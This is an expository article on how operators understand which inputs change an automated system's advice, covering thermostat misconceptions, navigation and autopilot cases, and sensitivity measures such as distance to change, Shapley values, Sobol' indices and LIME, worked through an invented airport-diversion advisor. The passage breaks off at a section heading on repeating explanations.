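# Which inputs change an automated system's advice: what operators believe, and displays that show input sensitivity

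## Inputs, settings and what operators believe about them

An automated system turns measurements and other facts into an action or advice. An autopilot uses airspeed and altitude, a medical decision aid uses a patient's age and test results, and a thermostat uses room temperature. The system's operator is the person who supervises it or decides whether to follow its advice. Most operators never see the calculation and rely on their beliefs about which readings affect the result, what a given knob does, and what would have to change for the system to advise something else. Researchers have found mistaken beliefs about these things among householders, drivers and ships' crews, and more recently among people who write instructions for chatbots.

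An input is a measurement or fact that the system may use, such as a sensor reading or a patient's age. Psychologists who study judgment call it a cue, and machine-learning engineers call it a feature. A setting, or parameter, such as a thermostat's target temperature, is a value that a person chooses and that may change how the system turns inputs into output. A reading on a screen or a dial on a panel still counts as an input or setting even if it has no effect on the output. An input or setting has influence if changing it changes the output under at least some conditions. There are several ways to measure influence.

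An operator's mental model is the set of beliefs about how a system works that the operator uses to predict what it will do. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe it as working knowledge of a system's dynamics, its structure and the causal links between its parts. They warn that it can suffer when a person stops controlling a process by hand and starts supervising a machine that does so. *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues, 2021) cites the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's observation that people's models of technology contain errors, gaps and areas of uncertainty. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a paper on AI writing assistants, repeats a distinction from earlier research between functional models, which cover how a person can use a system, and structural models, which cover how it works.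 A belief about which inputs change the advice is a modest piece of structural knowledge, since an operator can hold it without understanding the mechanism.

### The home thermostat

An ordinary household thermostat is a switch that responds to temperature. The furnace runs when the room is below the setting and stops when the room reaches it. A 1997 fact sheet from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), *Automatic and Programmable Thermostats*, lists as a misconception the idea that a higher setting draws more heat from the furnace or warms the house faster. The setting changes only how long the furnace runs. If a room is at 55°F, the furnace runs at the same output whether the dial is at 68°F or 80°F, and the room reaches 68°F at the same time. At the higher setting, the furnace then keeps running towards 80°F.

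Willett Kempton's *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986) describes two beliefs about thermostats that he found in interviews with Michigan residents. In the valve theory, which is mistaken, the thermostat works like a tap, and turning it further makes more heat flow. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and turns the furnace on and off to keep it even. One man compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. He thought a house kept a steady temperature because its occupant had found the setting at which incoming heat balanced the heat leaking away.

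Kempton had only rough figures for how common the valve theory was. Of the 12 people he interviewed in more detail, two gave it in full and at least three more in part. A Welsh study of 38 newly built houses found that 62% of residents expected a cold house to warm up quicker with the thermostat turned full up. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% said they would turn the dial past the temperature they wanted, depending on which questions they had just answered. From these figures, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. A later survey produced a figure within that range. In *Energy efficiency and the misuse of programmable thermostats*, Pritoni, Meier and colleagues (2015) report that 39% (give or take 7 points) of 192 people in the United States, questioned through an online work platform in 2010, agreed that a higher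 setting heats the house faster. However, people's beliefs may not fit the two categories as neatly as these percentages suggest. In *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, Revell and Stanton (2014) tried to sort British householders' models of the thermostat into the types that earlier researchers had described. They could recognise the feedback theory, but the other theories proved ambiguous.

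Kempton saw some merit in the valve theory. It correctly predicts that a higher setting burns more fuel, but for the wrong reason. The extra fuel actually replaces the additional heat that a warmer house loses through its walls. The theory also leads people to turn the dial up in very cold weather, which makes sense in a house whose outlying rooms get cold. A wrong model can therefore work well for years, which may be one reason it is hard to correct. Three people told Kempton that they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a spouse out of the valve theory.

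Whether a belief about a setting's influence is true depends on the particular installation. Many heat pumps have an electric backup heater, and the Air Force Special Operations Command warns in its energy-saving advice that turning the heat up sharply by hand may set it off. In a house with such a heater, a large turn of the dial can therefore change how the system makes heat. In its guide to thermostat controls, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) recommends a thermostat that starts the heat pump early and raises the temperature gradually to limit use of the backup heater.

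### Four questions an operator can get wrong

The valve theory is an error about one setting. More generally, an operator can be wrong about which inputs the system receives, which of those it uses, which matter at the moment, and which way each one moves the output. An operator can make one of these mistakes without the others, and they have different remedies.

Operators may not know which inputs a system is receiving. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in June 1995 after its navigation system lost the satellite positioning (GPS) signal and fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading alone. Lee and Seppelt recount that the crew followed the electronic chart for more than 24 hours without noticing that the signal was gone or that the error was growing. The crew could have made this mistake even if they understood how the system used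 GPS, because they didn't know it had stopped receiving the signal.

A system can receive an input without using it, and people can misjudge which inputs it uses. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski and colleagues (2026) studied how well people could work out what an algorithm was doing and predict its behavior. Participants who failed to find the right model overwhelmingly fell back on ideas that came readily to mind. They often mentioned engagement, roughly how much other people react to an item, whether or not the algorithm used it. Many of their models were wrong because they added unrelated features to the real ones. People also make the opposite error of overlooking an input that the system does use. Ghori and colleagues interviewed 40 users of recommender systems, which choose what to suggest on sites such as YouTube and Amazon. One user pressed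 the like button without considering that it might shape her recommendations; she had assumed that only her choice of videos did.

An input that the system uses may still have no effect in the present situation. The valve theory is wrong for this reason. The thermostat setting does influence the furnace, but in a room at 55°F, raising the setting from 68°F to 80°F doesn't change what the furnace is doing now. The same mistake is more dangerous with adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a chosen speed and at a distance from the car ahead. Lee and Seppelt compare a diagram of such a system's states with a diagram of what a driver takes those states to be. The system drops into standby when it would have to brake harder than 0.2 g (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity) or when the car slows below a minimum speed. It doesn't clearly signal this change, so the driver may still believe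 that the gap to the car ahead governs the brakes when it no longer does.

People can be wrong about whether changing a setting raises or lowers energy use. In a survey by Pritoni and colleagues, 36% of respondents believed that turning the heat down at night or in an empty house uses more energy than leaving it constant. According to NREL, the fuel needed to reheat the house roughly equals the fuel saved while it cooled, so every hour spent at the lower temperature saves energy (a heat pump with a conventional thermostat can be an exception). One of Kempton's informants described a husband who reached the mistaken view by reasoning from the feedback theory, which engineers endorse. He understood how the switch worked but left out the heat that a warm house loses.

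People can also be right about the direction of an input's effect but wrong about its size. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 participants predicted how strongly their system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour, would bring out traits such as empathy. The researchers compared these predictions with measurements taken inside the model. Higher predictions went with higher measured values for all 15 traits they could analyse, but predicted and measured levels differed significantly for 11. Participants overestimated the desirable traits and underestimated the undesirable ones.

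### Unused, inactive and missing inputs

An unused input is one that the system never takes into account. For a basic thermostat, outdoor temperature is an unused input. Cold weather makes the furnace run longer, but only by cooling the room. At a given room temperature, the thermostat behaves the same however cold it is outside. Some programmable models adjust when heating starts based on the outdoor temperature, so for those models it is a used input.

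An inactive input is one that the system uses but whose small changes currently have no effect. Room temperature is inactive when the room is at 55°F and the thermostat is set to 68°F, because the furnace would run at 54°F or 57°F too. Just below 68°F, a single degree determines whether it runs. An operator who changes an input once and sees no effect can't tell whether the input is unused or inactive. When predicting what the system will do, the operator can always ignore an unused input, but an inactive one may become decisive an hour later.

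In a third case, the system ignores an input that matters to the decision. When someone turns up the heat in a cold house, the air warms before the walls and furniture do. Kempton explains that the person radiates heat to those cold surfaces and so feels colder than the air temperature would suggest. Because the thermostat measures only the air, it stops the furnace while the occupant is still uncomfortable. Only the occupant can take the cold walls into account, for instance by setting the dial high for a while. Lee and Seppelt give an example with higher stakes, a flight-planning system that treats the weather forecast as certain. The chance that the forecast is wrong affects which route is best, but the system leaves it out, so the pilot has to account for it.

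People readily confuse whether a system uses an input with whether that input is relevant to the decision. *When more precision is worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants rated an AI that had to decide whether a situation was dangerous. Their ratings did not depend on whether the irrelevant background stayed the same or varied. One explanation in the paper is that they answered an easier question, how relevant the features were to danger, and ignored what the AI might be relying on. The paper also describes an earlier experiment with a system that only detected people. The experimenters told participants that it could not assess danger, but participants still marked it down more when the person it missed was in danger. An operator who reasons this way will credit the system with judgment it lacks and will not think to account for what it leaves out.

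### What a wrong belief costs

A wrong belief leads an operator to watch the wrong instrument, adjust a setting that does nothing, or accept advice based on a bad reading. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* watched a chart that kept placing the ship on its intended route, and did not heed other boats, lights on the shore or a change in the colour of the water. With better knowledge, they would have checked whether the chart was still using GPS data, although Lee and Seppelt put much of the blame on the display because it did not show the quality of its data.

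Useless adjustment is usually a less harmful mistake. Kempton examined automatic records from a New Jersey house where somebody changed the thermostat at least hourly whenever the family was awake, with settings from 61°F to 85°F. If the family held the valve theory, as he supposed, they were doing by hand what the thermostat would have done automatically, and they wasted fuel each time they forgot to turn it back down. A participant in the recommender interviews had cleared their cookies to get rid of unwanted videos, but this had no effect. The same mistake does more harm when time is short, because the operator uses the available minutes on a control that cannot help and may take the lack of response for a fault.

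A system that is otherwise working correctly can do harm when it acts on a bad reading. A thermostat in direct sunlight or a draft reacts to what NREL calls "ghost readings" and runs the furnace at the wrong times. The occupant can diagnose this only if they know that the thermostat responds to the air at that spot on the wall. Pilots have faced the same problem with far less time to solve it. In the 2009 Turkish Airlines accident near Amsterdam, the automatic throttle acted on a faulty altitude reading.

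### Kinds of evidence

Interviews and surveys record what people say they believe, so they are a natural starting point but unreliable on their own. Pritoni and colleagues paid respondents to photograph their thermostats and received 30 usable pictures. A third of the thermostats were on "hold", which overrides the programmed schedule, yet half of the owners of those thermostats had said that they used the schedule. Behavioural records show what people do but not why. Kempton's thermostat logs came from houses whose occupants he could not interview, and he admitted that constant changes to the dial might equally reflect a family quarrel about the temperature. A prediction test avoids some of these problems by asking people what the system will do and counting how often they are right. In Popowski and colleagues' study, people with completely incorrect models still predicted correctly 55%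 of the time on average, so a few correct predictions are weak evidence that someone understands a system.

Theory and computational tests need no participants. They can establish what a system responds to, or find states in which a given mental model must fail, as the cruise-control diagrams do, but they cannot measure how many drivers hold that model. Laboratory experiments are the strongest evidence about causes, because the experimenter decides which inputs count and therefore knows the right answer. However, the task is often artificial and the participants often have no professional experience of it. Trials with the intended users, such as pilots or physicians, are closer to real work but usually have fewer people and less control. Accident and operating reports show that a mistaken belief can survive training and contribute to real damage. They are poor evidence of frequency, since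 the same belief may have been present on many uneventful voyages that nobody investigated.

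## How the influence of an input is measured

Engineers and statisticians have several measures of how much an input influences a system's advice and under what conditions. These measures can rank the same inputs in different orders. The following invented example, which can be worked by hand, shows why.

An aircraft has to divert, and an automated advisor compares two airports, A and B. Each airport has a score from 0 to 100 for its weather, its runway and its services. The advisor combines them into a total:

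$$\text{total} = 0.6 \times \text{weather} + 0.3 \times \text{runway} + 0.1 \times \text{services}$$

It recommends the airport with the higher total unless the fuel margin (the flying time left before the aircraft must use its reserve) is under 30 minutes. In that case, it recommends the nearest airport, A.

| Input | Weight | Airport A | Airport B | Weight × (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.6 | 80 | 70 | −6 |
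| Runway | 0.3 | 60 | 80 | +6 |
| Services | 0.1 | 50 | 90 | +4 |
| Total | | 71 | 75 | +4 |

The fuel margin is 45 minutes, so the exception doesn't apply and the advisor recommends B, which leads by 4 points. The seven inputs are the six scores and the fuel margin. The three weights and the 30-minute limit are settings.

### Local sensitivity

Local sensitivity is how much the output changes for a small change in one input, starting from the present situation. If the output is a smooth function $f$ of the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_d$, the local sensitivity to input $i$ is the partial derivative at the present point $x^*$:

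$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x^*)$$

Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, describe this as historically the first approach to the subject. The analyst picks a typical value for every input, such as its mean, and calculates the derivatives there. An analyst who can run a system but has no formula for it can use a finite difference instead:

$$\frac{f(x^* + \Delta e_i) - f(x^*)}{\Delta}$$

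Here $\Delta$ is the size of the step, and $e_i$ means that only input $i$ moves.

If the output is B's lead over A, its local sensitivity is −0.6 to A's weather score, −0.3 to A's runway score and −0.1 to A's services score, so one more point for A's weather cuts the lead by 0.6. The sensitivities to B's scores are the same size but positive. Because each total is a weighted sum, these values hold for any scores. If the totals were nonlinear functions of the scores, the values would hold only near the current scores.

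At 45 minutes of fuel, a minute more or less changes neither the lead nor the recommendation, so the local sensitivity to fuel is zero. Fuel is an inactive input, just as room temperature is for a thermostat in a very cold house.

These figures depend on which output the analyst chooses. If the output is the recommendation itself, coded as 1 for B and 0 for A, every input has a derivative of zero, including weather, because no tiny change in any of them reverses the advice. A finite difference can detect a reversal only if the step is large enough. Adding 10 points to A's weather switches the recommendation to A, but adding 5 does not. Similarly, lowering fuel by 16 minutes reverses the recommendation, but lowering it by 10 does not. To interpret a reported sensitivity of zero, an operator needs to know the output and the step size.

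### Distance to change

Distance to change is the smallest change in one input that would alter the advice, with the others held fixed. If $g$ is the recommendation, the distance for input $i$ is the smallest $|\delta|$ for which

$$g(x^* + \delta e_i) \neq g(x^*)$$

When the advice depends on a weighted sum, the distance is the lead divided by the size of the local sensitivity. A's weather score would have to rise by 4 ÷ 0.6, or 6.7 points, for the airports to tie. Its runway score would have to rise by 13.3 points, or its services score by 40. Any larger rise changes the advice to A. Equal falls in B's scores would have the same effect. Fuel also has a distance, although its local sensitivity is zero. The aircraft would have to lose just over 15 minutes of margin to change the advice, because the exception applies only below 30 minutes.

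The same calculation works for settings. With the other weights fixed, the weight on weather would have to rise from 0.6 to 1.0 for the airports to tie. The airline would have to raise the fuel limit from 30 minutes to just over 45 to change the advice.

Distances in different units, such as 6.7 points for weather and 15 minutes for fuel, aren't directly comparable. Comparing them requires knowing how fast each input is likely to change. An aircraft circling in a holding pattern loses a minute of margin every minute, so fuel will reverse the advice in about a quarter of an hour. If A's weather score usually shifts by 3 points in an hour, a rise of 6.7 points in that time would be unusual. For services, a score of 90 is within the scale, but an airport won't gain the ground crew and hotel rooms needed to reach it while an aircraft is on its way.

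A distance for one input also assumes that everything else stays put. If A's weather rises by 4 points, B still leads by 1.6. If A's runway rises by 6, B still leads by 2.2. If both happen, A gains 2.4 + 1.8 = 4.2 points and the advice reverses, although each change was less than two-thirds of the distance shown for it. Such a combination is quite likely, since the rain that lowers a weather score also wets the runway. If a point counts the same on every scale, the nearest tie that A's scores can reach is a straight-line distance of

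$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2}} \approx 5.9$$

points away. To get there, weather rises by 5.2, runway by 2.6 and services by 0.9.

Changes that happen together can also cancel out. If B's weather alone fell by 10 points, A would lead by 2. If a storm front took 10 points off the weather at both airports, B would still lead by 4. In that second case, a pilot who saw only B's forecast worsen, and compared the fall with a displayed distance of 6.7, would wrongly expect the advice to switch to A. Once the fuel margin drops below 30 minutes, no weather score at either airport can change the advice, and all the distances for the scores become infinite until the margin recovers.

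### Contribution

Contribution is the share of the present output credited to one input, measured against a stated baseline. For a weighted sum, it is the weight times the difference from the baseline value $b_i$:

$$c_i = w_i (x_i - b_i)$$

With airport A as the baseline, weather contributes −6 to B's lead, runway +6 and services +4, which add up to the lead of 4. Weather has the greatest local sensitivity, but it counts against B, the airport that the advisor recommends. The two airports would tie without B's advantage in services, even though services have the smallest weight.

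A different baseline gives different contributions. Compared with a typical airport that scores 70 on everything, B is ahead by 5 points. Runway contributes 3 of those points, services 2 and weather none, even though B's weather and the weight given to weather have not changed.

Subtraction works here because the inputs don't interact. When they do, the effect of moving one input from its baseline value to its present value depends on which others have already moved. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of cooperation among players in a game, deals with this by averaging over every possible order:

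$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out input $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ have their present values and the rest have their baseline values. The bracket is the change in output when input $i$ joins the group, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The order makes no difference for the airport scores, so the Shapley values are again −6, +6 and +4.

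For the fuel rule, the order does matter. Suppose the baseline is an earlier flight with a fuel margin of 20 minutes and scores that favoured A, so the advisor recommended A. Treating the six scores as one block leaves two inputs and two orders. If fuel changes first, the advice stays at A because the scores still favour it, and the scores get all the credit for the later switch to B. If the scores change first, the advice stays at A because fuel is short, and fuel gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each input half. With a baseline margin of 60 minutes, fuel would get nothing. How much fuel contributed to the recommendation therefore depends on which flight is used as the baseline.

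Machine-learning engineers use a family of methods called SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) to calculate how much each input contributes to a learned model's output, although the results can still misrepresent what the model relies on. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) also lists SHAP as a way to judge an input's importance across a whole range of cases, which is the purpose of global sensitivity analysis.

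### Global sensitivity

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) contrasts local analysis, which describes a system at a single point, with global analysis, which covers every value an input is allowed to take. The simplest global analysis is a sweep, in which the analyst varies one input across its full range, holds the others fixed and plots the output. A sweep can reveal thresholds that a derivative misses. In the airport example, sweeping the fuel margin from 0 to 120 minutes would show a step in the output at 30 minutes.

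But the step appears only because B is ahead. If A had the higher total, the advisor would recommend A at every fuel margin, the plot would be flat, and fuel would look like an unused input. According to Iooss and Lemaître, engineers use such one-at-a-time tests more than any other method of sorting inputs. They describe one remedy, the Morris method, which repeats the test from many random starting points. The analyst calculates a finite difference at each point, then uses these to find the average size of an input's effect and how much that effect varies. A large average means the input matters, and large variation means its effect is nonlinear, depends on the other inputs, or both.

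Iooss and Lemaître try this on a simple model of a river that may overflow a dyke. The model has eight inputs, including river flow and dyke height, and two outputs, the overflow and the yearly cost. Using 45 runs, they found that the river's width, the length of the stretch and the upstream water level had no influence on either output, while dyke height was one of the inputs with a strong influence on cost. But when they fitted a straight-line model to 100 runs, dyke height's share of the variation in cost was 0.00. This is probably because a higher dyke costs more to build but prevents expensive floods, so a straight line through the results is nearly level. The straight-line model explained only about 70% of the variation in cost, a sign that its shares were unreliable. It explained 98% of the variation in overflow, and dyke height's share there was 0.26.

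Variance-based methods don't need a straight line. The analyst treats the inputs as random over their plausible ranges and asks how much of the variance of the output $Y$ comes from each. The first-order Sobol' index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X_i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The term $\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X_i)$ is the average output when input $i$ has a particular value and the others vary freely. The index is high if that average varies widely with the input's value. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) equivalently describes the index as the proportion of the variance that one can expect to remove by fixing the input.

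The total index adds every interaction in which the input takes part:

$$S_{T_i} = S_i + \sum_{j \neq i} S_{ij} + \dots = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

$S_{ij}$ is the share that inputs $i$ and $j$ produce only in combination, and $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the inputs except $i$. First-order indices add up to at most one (*Parametric Sensitivity Analysis*, 2025), but total indices can add up to more because an interaction between two inputs counts in the total of each.

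If all six airport scores vary independently and evenly between 0 and 100, and the output is B's lead, the two weather scores together account for 78% of the output's variance, the runway scores for 20% and the services scores for 2%. First-order and total indices are equal, since a weighted sum has no interactions. If the same advisor is used in a region with steady weather, where the weather scores vary only between 70 and 80, the weather share falls to 3%, while the runway share rises to 87% and the services share to 10%. A global index depends on both the system and the conditions it operates in, so an index calculated for one fleet or hospital may be wrong for another.

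The fuel rule shows what the total index adds to the first-order index. The output is the recommendation, and the scores are treated as a single input. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) notes that Sobol' also defined his indices for groups of inputs. Suppose that fuel is under 30 minutes on a quarter of flights and that the scores favour B on half of them, independently of fuel. The advisor then recommends B on 3/8 of flights, and the variance of the recommendation is 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/64. The chance of B is 1/2 with enough fuel and 0 with too little. The variance of this chance across flights is 1/4 × 3/4 × (1/2)² = 3/64, so fuel's first-order index is 3/15, or 0.2. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the scores. The remaining 0.2 is interaction, because the advisor recommends B only when there is enough fuel and the scores favour B. Fuel's total index includes this interaction,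 so it is 0.4, twice the first-order index.

Analysts commonly use total indices to decide which inputs they can ignore. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) recommends this use and says that first-order indices are typically used to rank inputs. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* treats an input as having no influence if its total index is close to zero. That rule is risky for someone designing a display. If only one flight in a hundred has less than 30 minutes of fuel, the total index for fuel is about 0.02. A designer who left fuel off the screen for that reason would hide it on the flights where it can decide the advice.

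Global indices also take a lot of computation. A system with $d$ inputs has $2^d - 1$ of them, or 127 for the seven inputs of the airport advisor, so most analysts calculate only the first-order and total indices. Iooss and Lemaître estimate that calculating one input's index to within 10% can take 10,000 model runs. A method that needs less computation averages the squared derivative over the whole range of the inputs. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* reports that such averages set an upper limit on the total index, provided that the function is smooth enough. The fuel rule is not smooth. The derivative of the recommendation with respect to fuel is zero at every margin except exactly 30 minutes, so the average is zero, although the total index is 0.4. Many automated systems have similar limits and switches, and in those systems this method can miss the inputs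 that a supervisor needs to watch.

Iooss and Lemaître's formulas assume that the inputs vary independently. This assumption is doubtful even in the invented example, because neighbouring airports usually share their weather and wet weather makes runways wet. If the two weather scores always rose and fell together by the same amount, weather would never change B's lead. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies the indices to image-recognition models, which have far more inputs, by hiding random parts of a picture and recording how the model's score changes. The first-order index measures a region's importance by itself, and the total index also includes its combinations with other regions.

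### Which measure answers which question

The measures disagree about the airport inputs even though the advisor is simple and its formula is fully known.

| Input | Local sensitivity of B's lead (size) | Distance to change | Contribution, with A as baseline | Share of the lead's variance, scores from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.6 per point | 6.7 points | −6 | 78% |
| Runway | 0.3 per point | 13.3 points | +6 | 20% |
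| Services | 0.1 per point | 40 points | +4 | 2% |
| Fuel margin | 0 | just over 15 minutes | 0 | 0% |

A pilot who asks why the advisor chose B needs the contributions, which show that B's better runway and services outweigh its worse weather. A pilot who asks what to watch during the next half-hour needs the distances, and should watch fuel first and A's weather second. An airline deciding where to spend money on better measurements would look at the variance shares and choose weather. The answer to one of these questions can mislead someone who is asking another. For example, "weather matters most" is true of three columns in the table, but a pilot who took it as the reason for choosing B would be wrong, because B's weather counts against it.

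Research on trust in automation has a similar distinction under slightly different names. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, surveyed what an automated system can report, besides its recommendation, to help a supervisor decide whether to accept it. They sort this extra information into seven kinds of content:

- similar past cases
- sensitivity
- influence
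- confidence or risk
- historic performance
- uncertainty
- the logic behind the output

The paper defines sensitivity content as information about how far one or more inputs would have to differ to change the output. This is distance to change rather than local sensitivity, which is how much the output responds to a small change in an input. For example, a court's risk-assessment tool would have predicted that a defendant was unlikely to reoffend if she had been 29 instead of 26. The paper defines influence content as information about how much the inputs drive the output, as when a system names prior convictions and age as the main factors in a decision.

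Their influence category covers both an input's weight and its contribution, which can conflict, as in the airport example. If the advisor reported weather as the input "most driving" its choice, the report would misstate the case for B, even though it matched the weights. A display of influence therefore needs to state whether it shows weight or contribution and, for a contribution, the baseline.

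Cancro and colleagues recommend uncertainty and sensitivity content. They argue that systems go wrong in use because a case differs from the training data or because the designers made a false assumption, so a supervisor needs information that exposes these mismatches. Distances to change help because they show the thresholds at which the system's output changes, which the supervisor can compare with their own. For example, a pilot who thinks a short runway should rule out an airport would notice that good weather can make up for a short runway in the system's advice. Cancro and colleagues base their recommendation on this reasoning, not on a comparison of displays, and leave it to future studies to find out which content helps most. They also blur their categories by suggesting that sensitivity content should highlight the features that drive decisions, which is how they define influence.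 They had less evidence to draw on for sensitivity content, under which they list only two works, than for influence content, under which they list ten.

### Checking a display against the machine

All the measures so far describe the system, but none shows whether an operator with a particular display and mental model could predict what the system will do. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal check for this in their work on cockpit automation. An early account, *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000), starts from four things: how the machine behaves, what the operator has to do, what the operator believes about the machine, and what the interface shows. It assumes that the machine is deterministic, so that in any given state it has only one response to each event.

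The analyst draws the machine and the operator's mental model as two diagrams of states, with arrows for the events that lead from one state to another, and then runs the diagrams side by side. Some machine events appear on the display and change the state in both diagrams. Some different events look the same to the operator. Others are invisible, so the machine changes state while the operator's model does not. Each state in the combined diagram pairs what the machine is doing with what the operator thinks it is doing. The analyst searches this diagram for two faults. The operator's model is wrong if the machine makes a move that has no counterpart in it. The model is too coarse if what the operator sees as a single event can lead to two outcomes that differ in a way that matters for the task, because the operator can then only guess which one will follow.

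This search can be applied to the airport advisor, with a display that shows the two totals but not the fuel margin, and a pilot who believes that the higher total always wins. At the start, the machine recommends B, as the pilot expects. The aircraft then holds for 16 minutes, the fuel margin falls from 45 minutes to 29, and the recommendation switches to A. Nothing else on the display has changed, so the pilot still expects B, and the search has found a state in which the pilot's prediction fails.

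Training the pilot in the fuel rule without showing fuel on the display doesn't solve the problem. The pilot knows that totals of 71 and 75 lead to B with enough fuel and to A without it, but can't tell which the system will recommend because the display looks the same in both cases. Adding fuel to the display without explaining the rule doesn't help either, because the pilot would read the number and not connect it with the choice of airport. Degani and colleagues treat these as separate faults, an inadequate interface and an inadequate mental model, and a designer has to repair both.

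They also use the method to find the least that a display must show. In their example, a machine has four states and three buttons, and the operator may press anything that does not lead to state 4. Among the permitted states, the operator needs to tell state 1 from states 2 and 3, but never 2 from 3. For the airport advisor, a lamp that lights when fuel drops under 30 minutes is enough if the pilot has to predict the present recommendation from the totals, but not if the pilot has to predict the recommendation after ten more minutes of holding. Margins of 45 and 35 minutes both leave the lamp dark, but after ten minutes the advisor still recommends B for the first aircraft and recommends A for the second. For this task, the display must show the number of minutes. Whether an input belongs on the display therefore depends on what the operator has to predict as well as on whether the system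 uses it.

Degani and colleagues examined a real case, the autopilot of a modern airliner. As the aircraft nears the altitude the pilot has selected, the autopilot automatically switches into a capture mode, which levels the aircraft off. If the pilot then selects a new altitude during a climb, the autopilot will level off there if the new altitude is above the point where capture began. If it is below that point, the aircraft keeps climbing with no altitude limit. The altitude where capture began is therefore an input that determines whether the aircraft levels off, but no cockpit display showed it. A careful reader of the training manual would wrongly conclude that the dividing line was the aircraft's current altitude. In the combined diagram, turning the altitude dial could lead to either outcome.

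Incident reports from pilots offer some support. In one, an aircraft had passed 26,500 feet on its way to 27,000 when a controller cleared it down to 24,000. The first officer dialled in the new altitude after capture had begun. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, and the crew noticed only when the controller asked for their altitude at 28,500 feet. The report shows that changing a setting in capture mode can have an effect that pilots don't expect. It is weaker evidence for the particular ambiguity the analysis found, because 24,000 feet was below both the point where capture began and the current altitude. The training manual's mistaken rule would have given the right prediction in this case. The crew either didn't know the rule or had no clear sign that it had taken effect.

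Other researchers have developed formal checks of this kind. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu explain that these checks are useful because failures often come from unexpected interactions between parts of a system, including the operator, and analysts need help exploring the possible combinations. The method requires a formal description of the machine and of the operator's beliefs. Degani and colleagues took the beliefs from a training manual, but real pilots may believe something else. A check of this type can show that a display sometimes forces its user to guess, but not how often that happens in service.

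The notion of guessing has a precise definition in Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*. An operator $h$ knows a fact $\varphi$ in state $s$ only if $\varphi$ is true in every state that looks the same to that operator:

$$s \models K_h\varphi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad s' \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } s' \text{ with } s' \sim_h s$$

When a car's brake-fluid lamp is off, the driver knows at most that the fluid is above the critical level. There could still be a leak. Similarly, a pilot who sees only the airport totals does not know that ten more minutes of holding would leave the advice unchanged, even if it would. Moses and Shamo give the example of a cockpit with a single "wheels up" indicator. When it is off, the wheels may be locked down or still moving, so the pilot cannot tell whether it is safe to land.

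This definition overstates what people know because it credits them with every logical consequence of what they can see. A chess player, for example, would know the result of a game after the first move. Moses and Shamo therefore propose a more modest account for human operators. A person knows what the display shows, draws some conclusions automatically (such as which of two numbers is larger) and then makes a single round of deductions from rules learned in training. A pilot who sees totals of 71 and 75 knows at once that B is ahead. The pilot has to subtract the totals, recall the weight on weather and divide the difference by it to find that 6.7 more points for A's weather would bring the airports level. An advisor that displayed all seven inputs and every weight would pass Degani and Heymann's check, but the pilot would still have to do that arithmetic, possibly in bad weather and with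 fuel running down.

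## Tests of whether explanations name the inputs that mattered

The airport advisor's formula fits on one line, so a display could calculate every sensitivity and distance exactly. Nobody can read such a formula out of a language model or a model made of hundreds of decision trees. Software has to estimate each input's influence by running the system on altered inputs, and a sensitivity display is only as accurate as those estimates. Researchers can test the estimates without recruiting operators. They repeat an estimate to see whether they get the same result, compare different methods, or plant an input whose effect they can observe and check whether the explanation names it.

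### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model around one case. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the system on each, and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. It then fits a straight-line formula to the results by choosing the coefficients $w$ and intercept $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_k \pi(z_k)\,\big[f(z_k) - b - w \cdot z_k\big]^2$$

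Here $z_k$ is an altered copy, $f(z_k)$ is the system's output for it, and $\pi(z_k)$ is its weight. The coefficients are the explanation. Each one resembles a local sensitivity but describes a neighbourhood instead of a point. The spread of the copies matters in the same way as the step size of a finite difference. In the airport case, fuel would get a coefficient clearly above zero only if some of the copies had a margin under 30 minutes.

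SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change. An exact calculation for 12 inputs needs the system's output for 4,096 groups of inputs. A common version, KernelSHAP, samples some of the groups and estimates the values by weighted least squares. Most systems can't run with an input missing, so KernelSHAP fills each gap with values from a set of background cases. The resulting values are contributions relative to that background, and they add up to the difference between the output for the case being explained and the average output for the background cases.

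LIME and SHAP can give different values for the same input and both be correct. For airport B's weather, LIME would give the local sensitivity of 0.6, while SHAP would give zero if the average weather score of the background airports equaled B's score.

### Repeating an explanation

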